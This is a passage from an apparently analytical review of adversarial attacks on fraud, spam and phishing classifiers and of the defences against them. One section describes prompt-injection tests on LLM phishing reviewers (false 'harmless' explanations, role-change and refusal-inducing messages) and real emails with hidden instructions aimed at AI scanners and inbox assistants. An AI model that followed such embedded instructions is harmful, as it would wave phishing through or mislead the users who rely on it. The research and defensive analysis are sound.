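Every attack test needs a limit on how much the attacker may change. Zeng and colleagues let each field move by up to 0.1 on a standardised scale, which for a numeric field means a tenth of its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values vary). This limit is convenient but has no fixed relation to money or effort. In the smaller Lending Club sample used in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), a tenth of a standard deviation is about 840 dollars for the loan amount and about 6,200 dollars for annual income. A borrower who asks for 840 dollars less gives something up, while one who overstates income by 6,200 dollars gives up nothing unless the lender checks. Zeng and colleagues call their limit a first stress test and want later work to use costs and profits.

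Kireev and colleagues had already done so. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they weigh the attacker's gain against the cost of the disguise, but in their model the gain differs from one fraud to the next. If a disguise costs 150 dollars, a fraud worth 200 dollars earns 50 and one worth 2,000 earns 1,850. Raising the cost of the disguise to 250 dollars would end the first fraud and barely affect the second. (*CaFA* (2025) similarly combines the rules of a database with an attacker who tries to keep effort low.)

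They applied this to IEEE-CIS, allowing changes to only three fields: card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three models, attacks succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of 10 dollars each, and 68% of the time with an unlimited budget. The average profit ranged from about 10 to 125 dollars per attack, depending on the model. Nearly every attack succeeded against the most vulnerable model, a neural network designed for tables. The researchers themselves estimated what each change would cost a criminal, so the profits are illustrative.

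Different attack budgets may explain much of the gap between these results and the 4.3 successes that Zeng and colleagues found on the same dataset with field limits, though the models and data preparation also differed. Kireev and colleagues' attacker could pay to replace one category with another. In Zeng and colleagues' test, each column of a category could change by only 0.1, so the column that started at 1 would always remain the largest, and the repair step would restore the original category. This budget rules out changes such as a fraudster switching to a different device. The figure of 4.3 is therefore weak evidence that such a model is safe, even though the fields in that test were realistic.

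### Which kind of model holds up best

The treatment of invalid records also affects which model looks best. Under the black-box attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network came first without constraints, with a PR-AUC of 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After filtering, it came last, with 0.432 against 0.548. On the loans, XGBoost came first without constraints and the ensemble came first after filtering. Many reports barely mention this step, though it could change which model a bank chooses.

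Neither ranking is a good guide to robustness. The version without constraints counts records that couldn't exist. The filtered version mostly measures ordinary performance, since the neural network's 0.432 is almost identical to the 0.433 it scored with no attack. A buyer would want the ranking with constraints built into the attack, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run the black-box attack that way. This gap is serious because XGBoost and similar programs are still common in fraud detection.

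Lunghi and colleagues simulated a fraudster who learns from each accepted or refused payment. Neural networks let through far more of these payments than random forests (a method that combines many decision trees), although the two models caught about the same amount of ordinary fraud. The difference was greatest when the fraudster had no influence over the payment history. Half the transactions in the test datasets were fraudulent, so the fraudster's success rates themselves wouldn't carry over to a bank.

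Fok and colleagues, by contrast, found that nearly all the altered records that fooled their logistic regression also fooled a random forest that wasn't used to produce them. But the attack shifted all the anonymous fields in the CCFD data at once, without any check that a real payment could produce such values, so the random forest may have failed on records that no thief could create.

### Defences

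Zeng and colleagues compared three responses to the white-box attack. The first was adversarial training, which engineers also use for text filters. The second was a simple range check, which pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. They also ran the ensemble, which is more a comparison with another model than a defence of the neural network. The PR-AUC under attack was:

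| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Range check | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The first three rows are from the protocol with constraints and field limits, and the CCFD row is from the one without constraints.

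Adversarial training did best wherever the constraints applied. On the loans, it brought the model back to about the 0.308 it had scored with no attack. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are less certain because they are not much larger than the variation between the three runs. The CCFD results are inconclusive because the test set contains only about ten frauds. One or two of them can change the score a lot, so the ensemble's good result there could be partly luck.

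The range check failed because altered values almost never trigger it. The attack moves a number by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the check reacts only at three. The check also flattens values that really are extreme, which can be a sign of fraud. That would explain why the model did worse with the check than without it on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Such a check may still catch typing errors or crude fakes, which this test didn't measure.

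The ensemble's score on IEEE-CIS fell below that of a random ranking, which is harder to explain because field limits had left the neural network almost unharmed there. At the least, the result is a reason not to assume that several models together are safer than one.

The good results for adversarial training come with a condition, which is that the model was trained on the same attack that it then faced. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested what happens when the two differ. They trained three kinds of model on Lending Club loans and let the attacker alter only what an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. Their main measure was the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, where 0.5 is guessing. For logistic regression it came out as follows:

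| Records in the test | Ordinary training | Training on the gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Altered by the gradient attack | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| Some values replaced by extremes | 0.861 | 0.855 |

Training on the attack more than made up for the damage, but it gave no protection against the cruder change in the last row, extreme values. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks as the most balanced option. For logistic regression, the mixture gave 0.929 against the gradient attack and 0.858 against extreme values, so it didn't solve the problem of extreme values either. They may destroy information about the borrower that no training can restore.

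The middle row is also suspicious: after training, the model did better on altered records (0.947) than on honest ones (0.898). This is probably because the attack altered only the defaulters' records. The model classified the same share of good borrowers correctly with and without the attack, as it would if their records were untouched. The alteration therefore distinguished defaulters from good borrowers, and the model learned to recognise it in training. On a live service, good borrowers may also polish their applications, and dishonest ones can polish theirs in a different style, so some of the gain from adversarial training in this test would probably disappear.

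Kireev and colleagues' version of adversarial training assumes that the attacker has a certain amount to spend, and it worked well up to that amount. When the defender had assumed 10 dollars and the attacker had 1,000, the attacks were highly profitable again. On the home loans, some settings that gave every record the same protection even raised the attacker's profit. Training that gave more protection to the most valuable targets did better, and it also helped against attackers who only had a fixed budget. A defender therefore has to estimate what fraudsters can spend and what they stand to gain, though a cautious underestimate of the fraudsters' costs is good enough.

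### False accounts, and payments that need no disguise

Companies that falsify their accounts face similar constraints, because the figures in a balance sheet have to add up. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) worked with accountants and a lawyer to model realistic changes to the reports of 402 companies with confirmed fraud. They could both raise the reported earnings and lower a widely used fraud score in 49% to 66% of the yearly reports, depending on how much they allowed each figure to change.

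The attack failed on the remaining third to a half of the reports. This is a better result for the score than it sounds, because the score is a public formula from the 1990s with eight ratios. Higher earnings tend to raise the score, so a company usually can't report higher earnings and lower its score at the same time. According to the theory of strategic classification, this kind of feature is preferable because a cheat can't change it without giving up something of value.

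All the payment tests above assume that the thief makes the payment and has to disguise it. Little public evidence shows how often such disguises work against the systems that banks actually run. But in much fraud now, scammers trick customers into sending the money themselves. The EBA reports that this is the main reason customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024. In these transfers, the account, device and payment history are all genuine, so the scammer has much less need to alter the record, and a model trained on disguised records may be no better at spotting the transfer.

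## Tests of false explanations and hidden instructions aimed at an AI reviewer

When a large language model (LLM) reviews a message, the sender can try to influence the decision by arguing in the message that it is harmless or by including instructions to the model. Unlike fraud models and naive Bayes filters, an LLM can understand a claim that a suspicious message is part of a staff training exercise. Platforms use LLMs as moderators partly because they take this kind of context into account.

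Hidden instructions can work because the model receives the service's instructions and the sender's text as one stream of words. Some models are far better than others at telling text they should read from instructions they should follow. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), the software developer Apollo Raines attributes the problem to models being unable to tell the two apart, which is too strong as a general rule.

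### False explanations and commands

A false explanation gives the reviewer misleading evidence. For example, the owner of a fake login page might claim that it belongs to a university course on security. A reviewer that accepts this claim is still assessing the page, but reaches the wrong conclusion. Prompt injection gives the reviewer a command, such as to return a particular verdict, and succeeds only if the reviewer follows it instead of assessing the content.

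False explanations and hidden instructions need different defences. An AI reviewer can ignore any command in the text it is judging, because honest senders rarely have a reason to include one. But it can't ignore every explanation, because some are true. Companies send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and journalists quote threats when reporting on them. The service needs information from outside the text to check an explanation.

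Researchers often call both false explanations and hidden instructions prompt injection. Some security companies also use the term for hiding harmless text that contains no explanation or instruction, which is closer to the old trick of padding spam with innocent words.

### Phishing sites that carry messages for the reviewer

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested false explanations and commands on language models that decide whether a website is a phishing site. Two of the three researchers work at NTT, a Japanese telecoms group. The attacker controls the whole site, including its address, code and images, but the site must still work as a phishing site and visitors mustn't notice the added text. The reviewer is an automated system that gives a language model the site's address, its code and a screenshot, so the model may read things that a visitor never sees.

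Koide and colleagues wrote 25 messages of five kinds. Five messages give a false explanation of why the site is harmless. Eight try to make the model adopt another role or a laxer standard. Four try to make it refuse to answer, five try to make it answer in a form that the next program can't read, and three try to waste its capacity on a pointless task. The researchers built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and added each message in eight ways, which made 2,000 pages.

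They also added messages to 25 real phishing sites, using three of the effects (false explanation, changed role and wasted capacity) in three ways each, which made 225 pages. Before the researchers added anything, every model had recognised all the constructed pages and real sites as phishing.

The attack success rates below count every page for which the system failed to return the verdict "phishing", including refusals and unusable answers as well as pages that the model called harmless. The short prompt only asks whether the site is phishing, while the detailed prompt explains what to inspect. InjectDefuser is the researchers' own defence.

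| Pages and set-up | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Gemma 3 27B (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed, short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Constructed, detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Constructed, InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Real sites, short prompt | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Real sites, detailed prompt | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |
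| Real sites, InjectDefuser | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |

The constructed pages should have been easy to judge, since they imitated famous brands at meaningless random addresses. But with the short prompt, the added text made the weakest model misjudge more than 80% of them. The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse on the constructed pages.

False explanations were the most effective kind of message. With the short prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of the constructed pages with GPT-5 and on 97.3% with Grok 4 Fast. They made up a fifth of the messages, so the average for the other four kinds on GPT-5 must have been about

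(39.9% − 0.2 × 58.3%) / 0.8 ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives 57% for Grok 4 Fast. Messages that tried to change the model's role also worked well, according to Koide and colleagues.

The harm from the remaining kinds depends on what the service does when it gets no usable verdict. In several cases the model's written reasoning still listed signs of phishing, but its answer was in a form that the software couldn't process. The attacker succeeds if the service lets such a page through. If the service holds the page for a person to check, the attacker has only added to the reviewers' workload, and the rates in the table overstate evasion.

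Giving the model a narrower task didn't remove the problem. Koide and colleagues tested two small tasks taken from existing phishing detectors, each on 40 altered pages. The failure rate ranged from 2.5% to 25% when the model only had to decide whether a page asked for login details, and from 2.5% to 12.5% when it only had to name the imitated brand. These figures are rough because each page accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

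### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser marks everything from the page as untrusted by placing it between two boundary markers that contain a random identifier. The attacker can't predict the identifier, so it is hard to fake the end of the untrusted section and pass off later text as the service's own instructions. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as evidence about the page and never as instructions. It also warns the model about claims that a site exists for research or teaching. InjectDefuser splits the site's address into parts to make the registered domain easier to see.

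The defence can also include software that works out which brand the page seems to represent, looks up that brand's genuine domains in a list, and adds them to the prompt. A page that imitates Spotify on an unrelated domain then conflicts with the list, whatever explanation the page gives. Koide and colleagues treat this check as optional, because somebody has to keep the list complete and up to date. The attacker can still partly influence the check, because the software takes the brand's name from the page.

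Finally, InjectDefuser uses a program to check that the model's answer contains the required fields, each with the right type of value, and nothing else. The program repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation, so an attack that garbles the answer can raise suspicion instead of disabling the check unnoticed.

With all three parts in place, the messages defeated GPT-5 on five of the 2,000 constructed pages and 20 of the 225 pages from real sites. The test on real sites used fewer kinds of message, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because every kind rarely worked on the constructed pages. GPT-5 seems to be harder to defend on real phishing pages, though the 225 pages come from only 25 sites.

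The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Llama 4 Maverick still failed on about half of the real sites. In another test, which left the attacker much less room for text, Grok 4 Fast failed on 8% of pages with InjectDefuser and 2% with the detailed prompt.

Koide and colleagues measured false alarms on 250 ordinary, little-known websites. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, Llama 4 Maverick 3.6% and Grok 4 Fast 4.4%, all close to their rates with the short prompt. Gemma 3's rate rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so part of its improvement against attacks probably came from flagging more sites in general. The test didn't focus on sites with honest explanations, such as a real university training page, which a rule against believing explanations is most likely to harm.

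Each check took GPT-5 almost 15 seconds on average, including about three seconds added by the defence. That is acceptable for a queue of suspicious websites but far too slow for a card payment.

This was a static test. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) cites a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents with instructions hidden in outside material. All 13 leading models were vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 5% of the time against the strongest model and 59% of the time against the weakest. Agents do a different job from phishing detectors, but as with LLM moderators, a low failure rate in a single round doesn't show that a detector would withstand repeated attempts.

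### Phishing emails with added commands

The results for email look much milder. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) built a test framework called LLM-PEA and used it on three models. They first measured accuracy on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 safe ones. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language. They also added commands or false assurances to phishing emails, and translated a small set of mostly safe emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

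| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered emails | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Phishing missed after rewriting | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Phishing missed with one added command | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Phishing missed after rewriting, with added commands or assurances | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| False alarms on English emails | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| False alarms on translated emails | 13.7% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

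The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but its own tables show between 0% and 12.7%.

The rewriting result is fairly easy to interpret, because Hasan and colleagues chose emails that all three models had caught in their original form. The result for one added command is harder to interpret, because that test used all 1,000 original phishing emails, including any that a model would have missed anyway. Grok-3 got 12% of its decisions wrong on unaltered mail, so its 12.3% in this test may reflect little more than ordinary mistakes.

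The fourth row is the most informative because it tests the same 189 rewritten emails in six versions, each with a different added message, for a total of 1,134. GPT-4o had missed eight of the rewritten emails, so it would have missed 6 × 8 = 48 in this test if the added text had made no difference, but it missed 13. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 33, compared with an expected 144. The added commands and assurances thus made the phishing easier for these two models to catch, presumably because instructions on how to classify an email make it look suspicious. Grok-3 had missed none of the rewritten emails but missed 18 with the added text.

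This seems to conflict with the results of Koide and colleagues, but the two teams counted successful attacks differently. Koide and colleagues counted a refusal or an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, whereas Hasan and colleagues left unreadable answers out of the analysis. They also used different models, material and added messages. Because of these differences, the email results don't show that email is the safer setting.

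Translating the emails into Bangla, Chinese or Hindi hardly helped phishing get through. The models missed at most one of the nine phishing emails in each language, though a moderate drop in detection could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample. The evidence of harm to honest people who write in these languages is much clearer, because false alarms increased, tenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

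Koide and colleagues searched for real phishing sites with instructions aimed at AI detectors and found no clear examples. Security companies have found several emails with instructions aimed at AI systems, though not all of these instructions target filters.

The reports from October 2026 concern inbox assistants, the tools that summarise a person's mail. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Barracuda describes a campaign that combined an ordinary lure for the human reader with hidden instructions for the assistant. The instructions could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored it might go back and open it. In another example, an attacker used an invoice email to try to make the summary falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority task.

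Such an attack takes place after the filter has made its decision. The email first has to reach the inbox, and in Barracuda's sample, a trusted-looking sender helped it past the reputation checks. Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz, who retells the same findings, gives a success rate. Arntz adds that hidden text reaches the model only if the assistant's software passes it on, which varies by tool. Before October, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts hidden inside harmless-looking emails to assistants.

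Other emails did target filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake invoice, sent in September 2025, with hidden text that instructed an AI scanner to classify it as harmless. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report a password-stealing campaign with hidden text meant to distract a security model from the phishing content. Their employer, the email security company Sublime, flagged the messages, partly because the target company had never received email from the sender's domain before.

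Overt commands seem to be rare, however. Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, put them at less than 1%, apparently of the injection attempts that the company sees. Far more often, attackers hide ordinary harmless text in a phishing email so that an AI filter takes the whole message for a newsletter or a story. (Borrowing also happens in the other direction: Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report that invisible characters known from prompt injection now disguise words from email filters.)

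These reports show that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed. Sublime, which sells the product that caught these examples, has no comparable record of the messages it missed.

### Refund claims, insurance claims and appeals

Many reviews invite the sender to explain. A customer explains why a payment was genuine, a claimant describes a loss, or a user appeals the removal of a post. The reviewer can't ignore this text the way InjectDefuser ignores a website's claims about itself, because the purpose of the review is to consider the explanation.

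There is very little public evidence on how AI reviewers handle false explanations in such cases. Gabani surveyed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, moderation and related security work, and none tested a fraud-review system from start to finish against several kinds of attack. One of the most detailed studies evaluated an automated investigator on 500 card-fraud investigations but included no adversarial test. In a targeted search covering January 2024 to May 2026, Gabani also found no study of the design, evaluation or outcomes of appeals in moderation that uses language models.

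No published test of false stories in insurance or refund claims has been found either. This finding is less certain, because Gabani didn't search for those subjects separately, and companies have reasons to keep their own tests private.

The closest evidence therefore comes from the false explanations on phishing sites, which show that a model can accept an unsupported claim even when the rest of the page contradicts it. The success rates can't be applied to refunds or appeals, where the model has other records to consult and some explanations are true.

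### Facts that the sender can't write

A good story is useful evidence only if honest people are more likely to tell it than dishonest ones. The odds arithmetic of naive Bayes applies here too:

odds that a claim is honest = odds before the review × ratio for the record × ratio for the story

Each ratio is how common that evidence is among honest claims, divided by how common it is among false ones.

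Suppose nine in ten customers who report a missing parcel are honest, so the odds start at 9 to 1. One customer's record shows a confirmed delivery and several similar claims in recent months, a pattern that is 20 times as common among false claims. The odds fall to 9/20, a 31% chance that the claim is honest. The customer also sends a detailed and convincing account. If 80% of honest customers could write one but only 20% of cheats, the ratio is 4 and the chance rises to 64%. If a language model lets cheats write equally convincing accounts, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 31%. (All these figures are invented.)

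A reviewer that still treats good writing as a sign of honesty would therefore approve claims that are probably false. An honest customer with an unlucky record also can no longer improve their case much by explaining it well.

Information that the sender can't write, such as the age of an account, its past payments or a courier's delivery scan, is still useful evidence. It resembles the fields that an attacker can't change in a payment record. InjectDefuser's list of genuine domains and Sublime's check on whether a sender has written to a company before also use this kind of information.

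A service can also check a statement against its own records. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) describes a login system in which a language model writes questions from a user's stored data and then judges the answers. It accepted 99.5% of correct answers that were worded differently from the stored ones, and 0.1% of wrong answers. Persuasive wording helps little because the answer has to match a fact, but someone who has stolen the facts could still pass. Chan and Chan also found that the models drew too many questions from the beginning and end of a document, which would make them easier to prepare for. Their system therefore draws questions from every part.

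Account history also has limits. A thief who takes over an old account inherits its good record, and the campaign that Scholten and Filar describe used compromised business accounts. An honest new user has no history. Gabani points out that legitimate case files can contain text that an attacker wrote. A stored chat with customer support shows what the customer said and when, but not whether it was true.

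## Experiments on making filters harder to evade

When facts that a sender can't write, such as an account's age, are missing or uninformative, a service has to judge a message mostly by its text. Researchers have tried several ways of making text classifiers harder to fool, and most work well against the disguise they were designed for. It is less clear how well they would work against an attacker who knew about the defence, because only some of the experiments included such an attacker.

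### Undoing the disguise

Besides removing invisible characters, normalisation can convert text to lower case and replace letters from other alphabets with the ordinary letters they resemble. Spelling repair replaces an unknown word with the nearest word in a dictionary, and word splitting separates words the sender has run together. If these steps succeed, the classifier receives the words it was trained on.

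In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues trained phishing classifiers twice, once on emails with basic cleaning and once on emails that also had their spelling repaired and words split. An attacking program with full access to each classifier changed letters in about 500 phishing emails until the classifier let them through. The researchers then cleaned these emails and classified them again. The table shows how many the classifiers caught the second time. The false alarms are out of 22,458 genuine emails and are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

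| Classifier | Disguised phishing caught, basic cleaning | Disguised phishing caught, with repair | False alarms, basic cleaning | False alarms, with repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 16% | 94% | 851 | 979 |
| Neural network | 18% | 89% | 803 | 1,238 |
| Random forest | 16% | 87% | 1,231 | 612 |
| Support vector machine | 85% | 78% | 1,324 | 1,233 |

Repair let three of these classifiers catch most of the disguised emails, but it worsened some of their results on undisguised mail. There, the neural network flagged 435 more genuine emails and caught only 136 more phishing emails. The random forest raised fewer false alarms but missed 1,049 phishing emails instead of 631. Of the five classifiers tested against this attack, only the support vector machine had a better combined score for misses and false alarms after the extra cleaning, although Kulal and colleagues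 write that the cleaning consistently improved results on later mail.

Repair also worked less well when the emails were more heavily disguised. Against a different attack, which altered more than half of the words, it recovered 56% of the emails for logistic regression and 63% for the neural network. On 88 phishing emails written by language models, whose fluent text left nothing to repair, four of the five classifiers did worse with repair than without it.

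The attacker in this test didn't know about the repair and worked against the classifier alone. The attack program stopped changing each email as soon as it passed, so many emails may have only just crossed the threshold, and almost any later change could get them caught again. That would explain why basic cleaning alone let the support vector machine catch 85% of the emails that had evaded it. An attacker who tested emails against the whole system would drop the changes that the repair undoes and keep the others.

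Another option is to leave the spelling alone and make the classifier less sensitive to it. Google designed RETVec, a text vectorizer (the component that turns words into numbers), to give a misspelled word nearly the same numbers as the correct one (*RETVec*, 2023). Google's *improving text classification* (2023) reports that putting RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false-alarm rate by 19.4%, and reduced the classifier's time on Google's AI chips by 83%. It is unusual for both error rates to improve, since moving a classifier's threshold lowers one and raises the other.

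If the 38% is a relative rise in the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most 72% of the spam in the comparison, because 72% × 1.38 is almost 100%. The figure therefore probably describes one classifier among Gmail's several layers, or a difficult part of the mail. It doesn't mean that 38% less spam reached people's inboxes. A follow-up, *RETSim* (2023), applies the same idea to measuring how similar two texts are, which can help a filter recognise altered copies of known spam.

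A filter can also read a picture of the message instead of its underlying characters. Software draws the message as it would appear on the recipient's screen, and a text-recognition program or a model that accepts images reads the result. Invisible characters disappear, and look-alike letters appear as the letters they imitate. This method is slower than reading characters, and it doesn't help against a scam that the sender has reworded.

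It also fails if the hidden text reaches the classifier by another route. The reviewers that Koide and colleagues tested received a screenshot of each page as well as its code, and the added text still misled them. A service could flag any difference between the picture and the characters as suspicious, but this would produce false alarms because ordinary newsletters often contain hidden preview text.

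### Counting only incriminating words

Normalisation does nothing about padding, because the added words are correctly spelled. A non-negative classifier deals with padding by ignoring all evidence of innocence. In the earlier naive Bayes example, three suspicious words gave odds of 160 to 1, and five reassuring words reduced them to 5 to 1, below the blocking threshold of 20 to 1. If every reassuring word instead has a ratio of 1, the calculation becomes

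160 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 160

The odds stay at 160 to 1 however many such words the sender adds, so he or she has to remove suspicious words instead. Removing the strongest, which has a ratio of 8, lowers the odds to exactly 20 to 1, and the filter still blocks the message. The sender therefore has to remove two of the three words, and probably much of the sales pitch with them.

Fleshman and colleagues built a filter in which added words can't lower a message's spam score. They used logistic regression and set any negative weight to zero after each training step. Innocent words still affect where training places the threshold, but not the score of a new message. The researchers tested the filter on two public collections of about 38,000 and 75,000 emails, assuming an attacker who knew the model and its weights but could only add words. Adding seven well-chosen words got every spam message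 past the ordinary classifier on the first collection, and four were enough on the second. With the non-negative classifier, adding words didn't get any spam through, however many the attacker added.

The change lowered accuracy on unpadded mail from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second. Even on the second collection, the filter missed 6% of spam instead of 0.1%. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 7% of genuine mail, which no email provider could accept. This happens because genuine messages contain suspicious words too. A pharmacist's email may contain several, and the rest of the message can no longer offset them.

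Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both classifiers and relying on the non-negative one only during an attack. They observed that its confidence drops during attacks, and this drop could signal when to switch.

Even then, the guarantee covers only added words, and a sender can still remove evidence by misspelling the suspicious ones. Non-negative weights therefore work well alongside normalisation, which handles misspellings but not added words.

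### Choosing which words to count

A less drastic approach is to choose the filter's vocabulary with an attacker in mind, and not for accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues chose the words that maximise

accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

Hardness of evasion is the average number of changes needed to evade the filter, rescaled so that the hardest option scores 1. The method multiplies it by a weight, λ, and adds the result to accuracy. In an invented example with λ at 0.5, a vocabulary that gives 98% accuracy and takes 3 changes to evade scores 0.98 + 0.5 × 3/6 = 1.23. Another that gives 97.5% accuracy and takes 6 changes scores 0.975 + 0.5 × 6/6 = 1.475, so the method picks the second. It builds the vocabulary one word at a time and simulates an attack on every candidate.

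Zhang and colleagues used 500 candidate words from a public spam collection and tested filters against two attackers, each allowed to change up to 20 words per message. One attacker knew the classifier completely, while the other knew only the vocabulary and trained a substitute classifier on 500 emails to practise on. The researchers set every filter to flag 1% of genuine mail, so that none could look robust just by blocking more messages.

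With no attack, the two ways of choosing words did about equally well. Against either attacker, the new method always caught more spam. This is a better trade-off than non-negative weights offer, but even the attacker with only a substitute could evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words. The defence makes spammers change more words, which helps only if each change has some drawback for the spammer.

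Across the experiment's 200 classifiers, how evenly a filter spread its weights over many words had almost no correlation with how hard it was to evade in the simulated attacks. Earlier researchers had assumed that even weights make a filter hard to evade. Designers therefore still need to simulate attacks to measure how hard a filter is to evade.

### Training on altered posts and switching off parts of the model

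Neural classifiers don't have one weight per word, so engineers more often use adversarial training. Kulal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which adversarial training raised a BERT phishing classifier's combined score for misses and false alarms from 86.2% to 91.7%.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) compared two forms of adversarial training with a defence that needs no retraining. BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, each have 144 attention heads, small components that control how strongly the words in a text affect one another. The researchers attacked each model by replacing words in posts, then switched off one head at a time to find which ones made the altered posts harder to classify. The defence switches off the two heads that did so most.

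They used two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. One form of adversarial training adds altered posts to the training data. The other slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increases the model's error. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary posts, then on altered posts:

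| Model and data | No defence | Two heads off | Shifted numbers | Altered posts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

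The zeros in the first column exaggerate how vulnerable the undefended model is. The altered posts include only those on which the attack had succeeded, so the model necessarily gets almost all of them wrong. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the posts it was tried on, depending on the model and the data.

Switching off heads seems the best choice on Jigsaw, since it fixed most of the altered posts and hardly worsened results on ordinary ones. But most of those fixes reduced false alarms and didn't stop anyone from evading the filter. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw posts that the researchers attacked were toxic, and the attack also altered harmless posts to make the model call them toxic. It fooled BERT on 5,026 posts, so at least 4,443 of them (88%) were harmless posts that BERT now flagged as toxic.

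The researchers also varied the share of toxic posts in the test, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. For BERT on Jigsaw, switching off heads raised accuracy on altered posts by 66.5 percentage points when 10% of posts were toxic, and by 7.3 when 90% were. If T is the gain on toxic posts and H the gain on harmless ones, then

0.1 × T + 0.9 × H = 66.5

0.9 × T + 0.1 × H = 7.3

The solution is H ≈ 74 and T ≈ 0, so the defence rescued almost none of the toxic posts that had evaded BERT. The same calculation gives a similar result for RoBERTa. It also implies that the share of unaltered toxic posts caught fell by about 21 percentage points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa. On Jigsaw, the change mostly made the models less likely to label any post toxic. The overall loss in performance looked small only because toxic posts were rare. Furniturewala and Zubiaga themselves describe these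 heads as selective detectors of toxic content.

The ToxiGen results are better evidence about evasion. Switching off heads improved results on toxic posts by about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, but adding altered posts to the training data did better overall, with no loss on ordinary posts. The other form of adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa scored 69% on altered posts after one pass through the training data and 12% after the second, and the table gives only the best pass.

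The researchers made the altered posts to fool the original models, so the attacker in these comparisons hadn't adapted to any of the defences.

The benefit of switching off heads also varied with the group a post mentions. For BERT on Jigsaw, the average gain in a separate, larger set of altered posts was 67 points, but it was 50 for posts that mention Black people and 90 for those that mention Hindus. On ToxiGen, gains ranged from about 10 points for posts about Chinese people to 43 for posts about Native Americans. Several of the extreme Jigsaw figures, including the one for Hindus, come from fewer than 30 posts, and the ToxiGen set had only about 700 altered posts for 13 groups. A service that adopts such a defence should still check each group separately, because an average can hide a group that benefits little.

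### Retraining on new messages

Retraining a filter on new examples is the oldest remedy, and it doesn't require predicting attackers' next disguise. Comparing Lowd and Meek's results with those of *EvoHarmBench* suggests that retraining works when the new examples show the disguise attackers are currently using.

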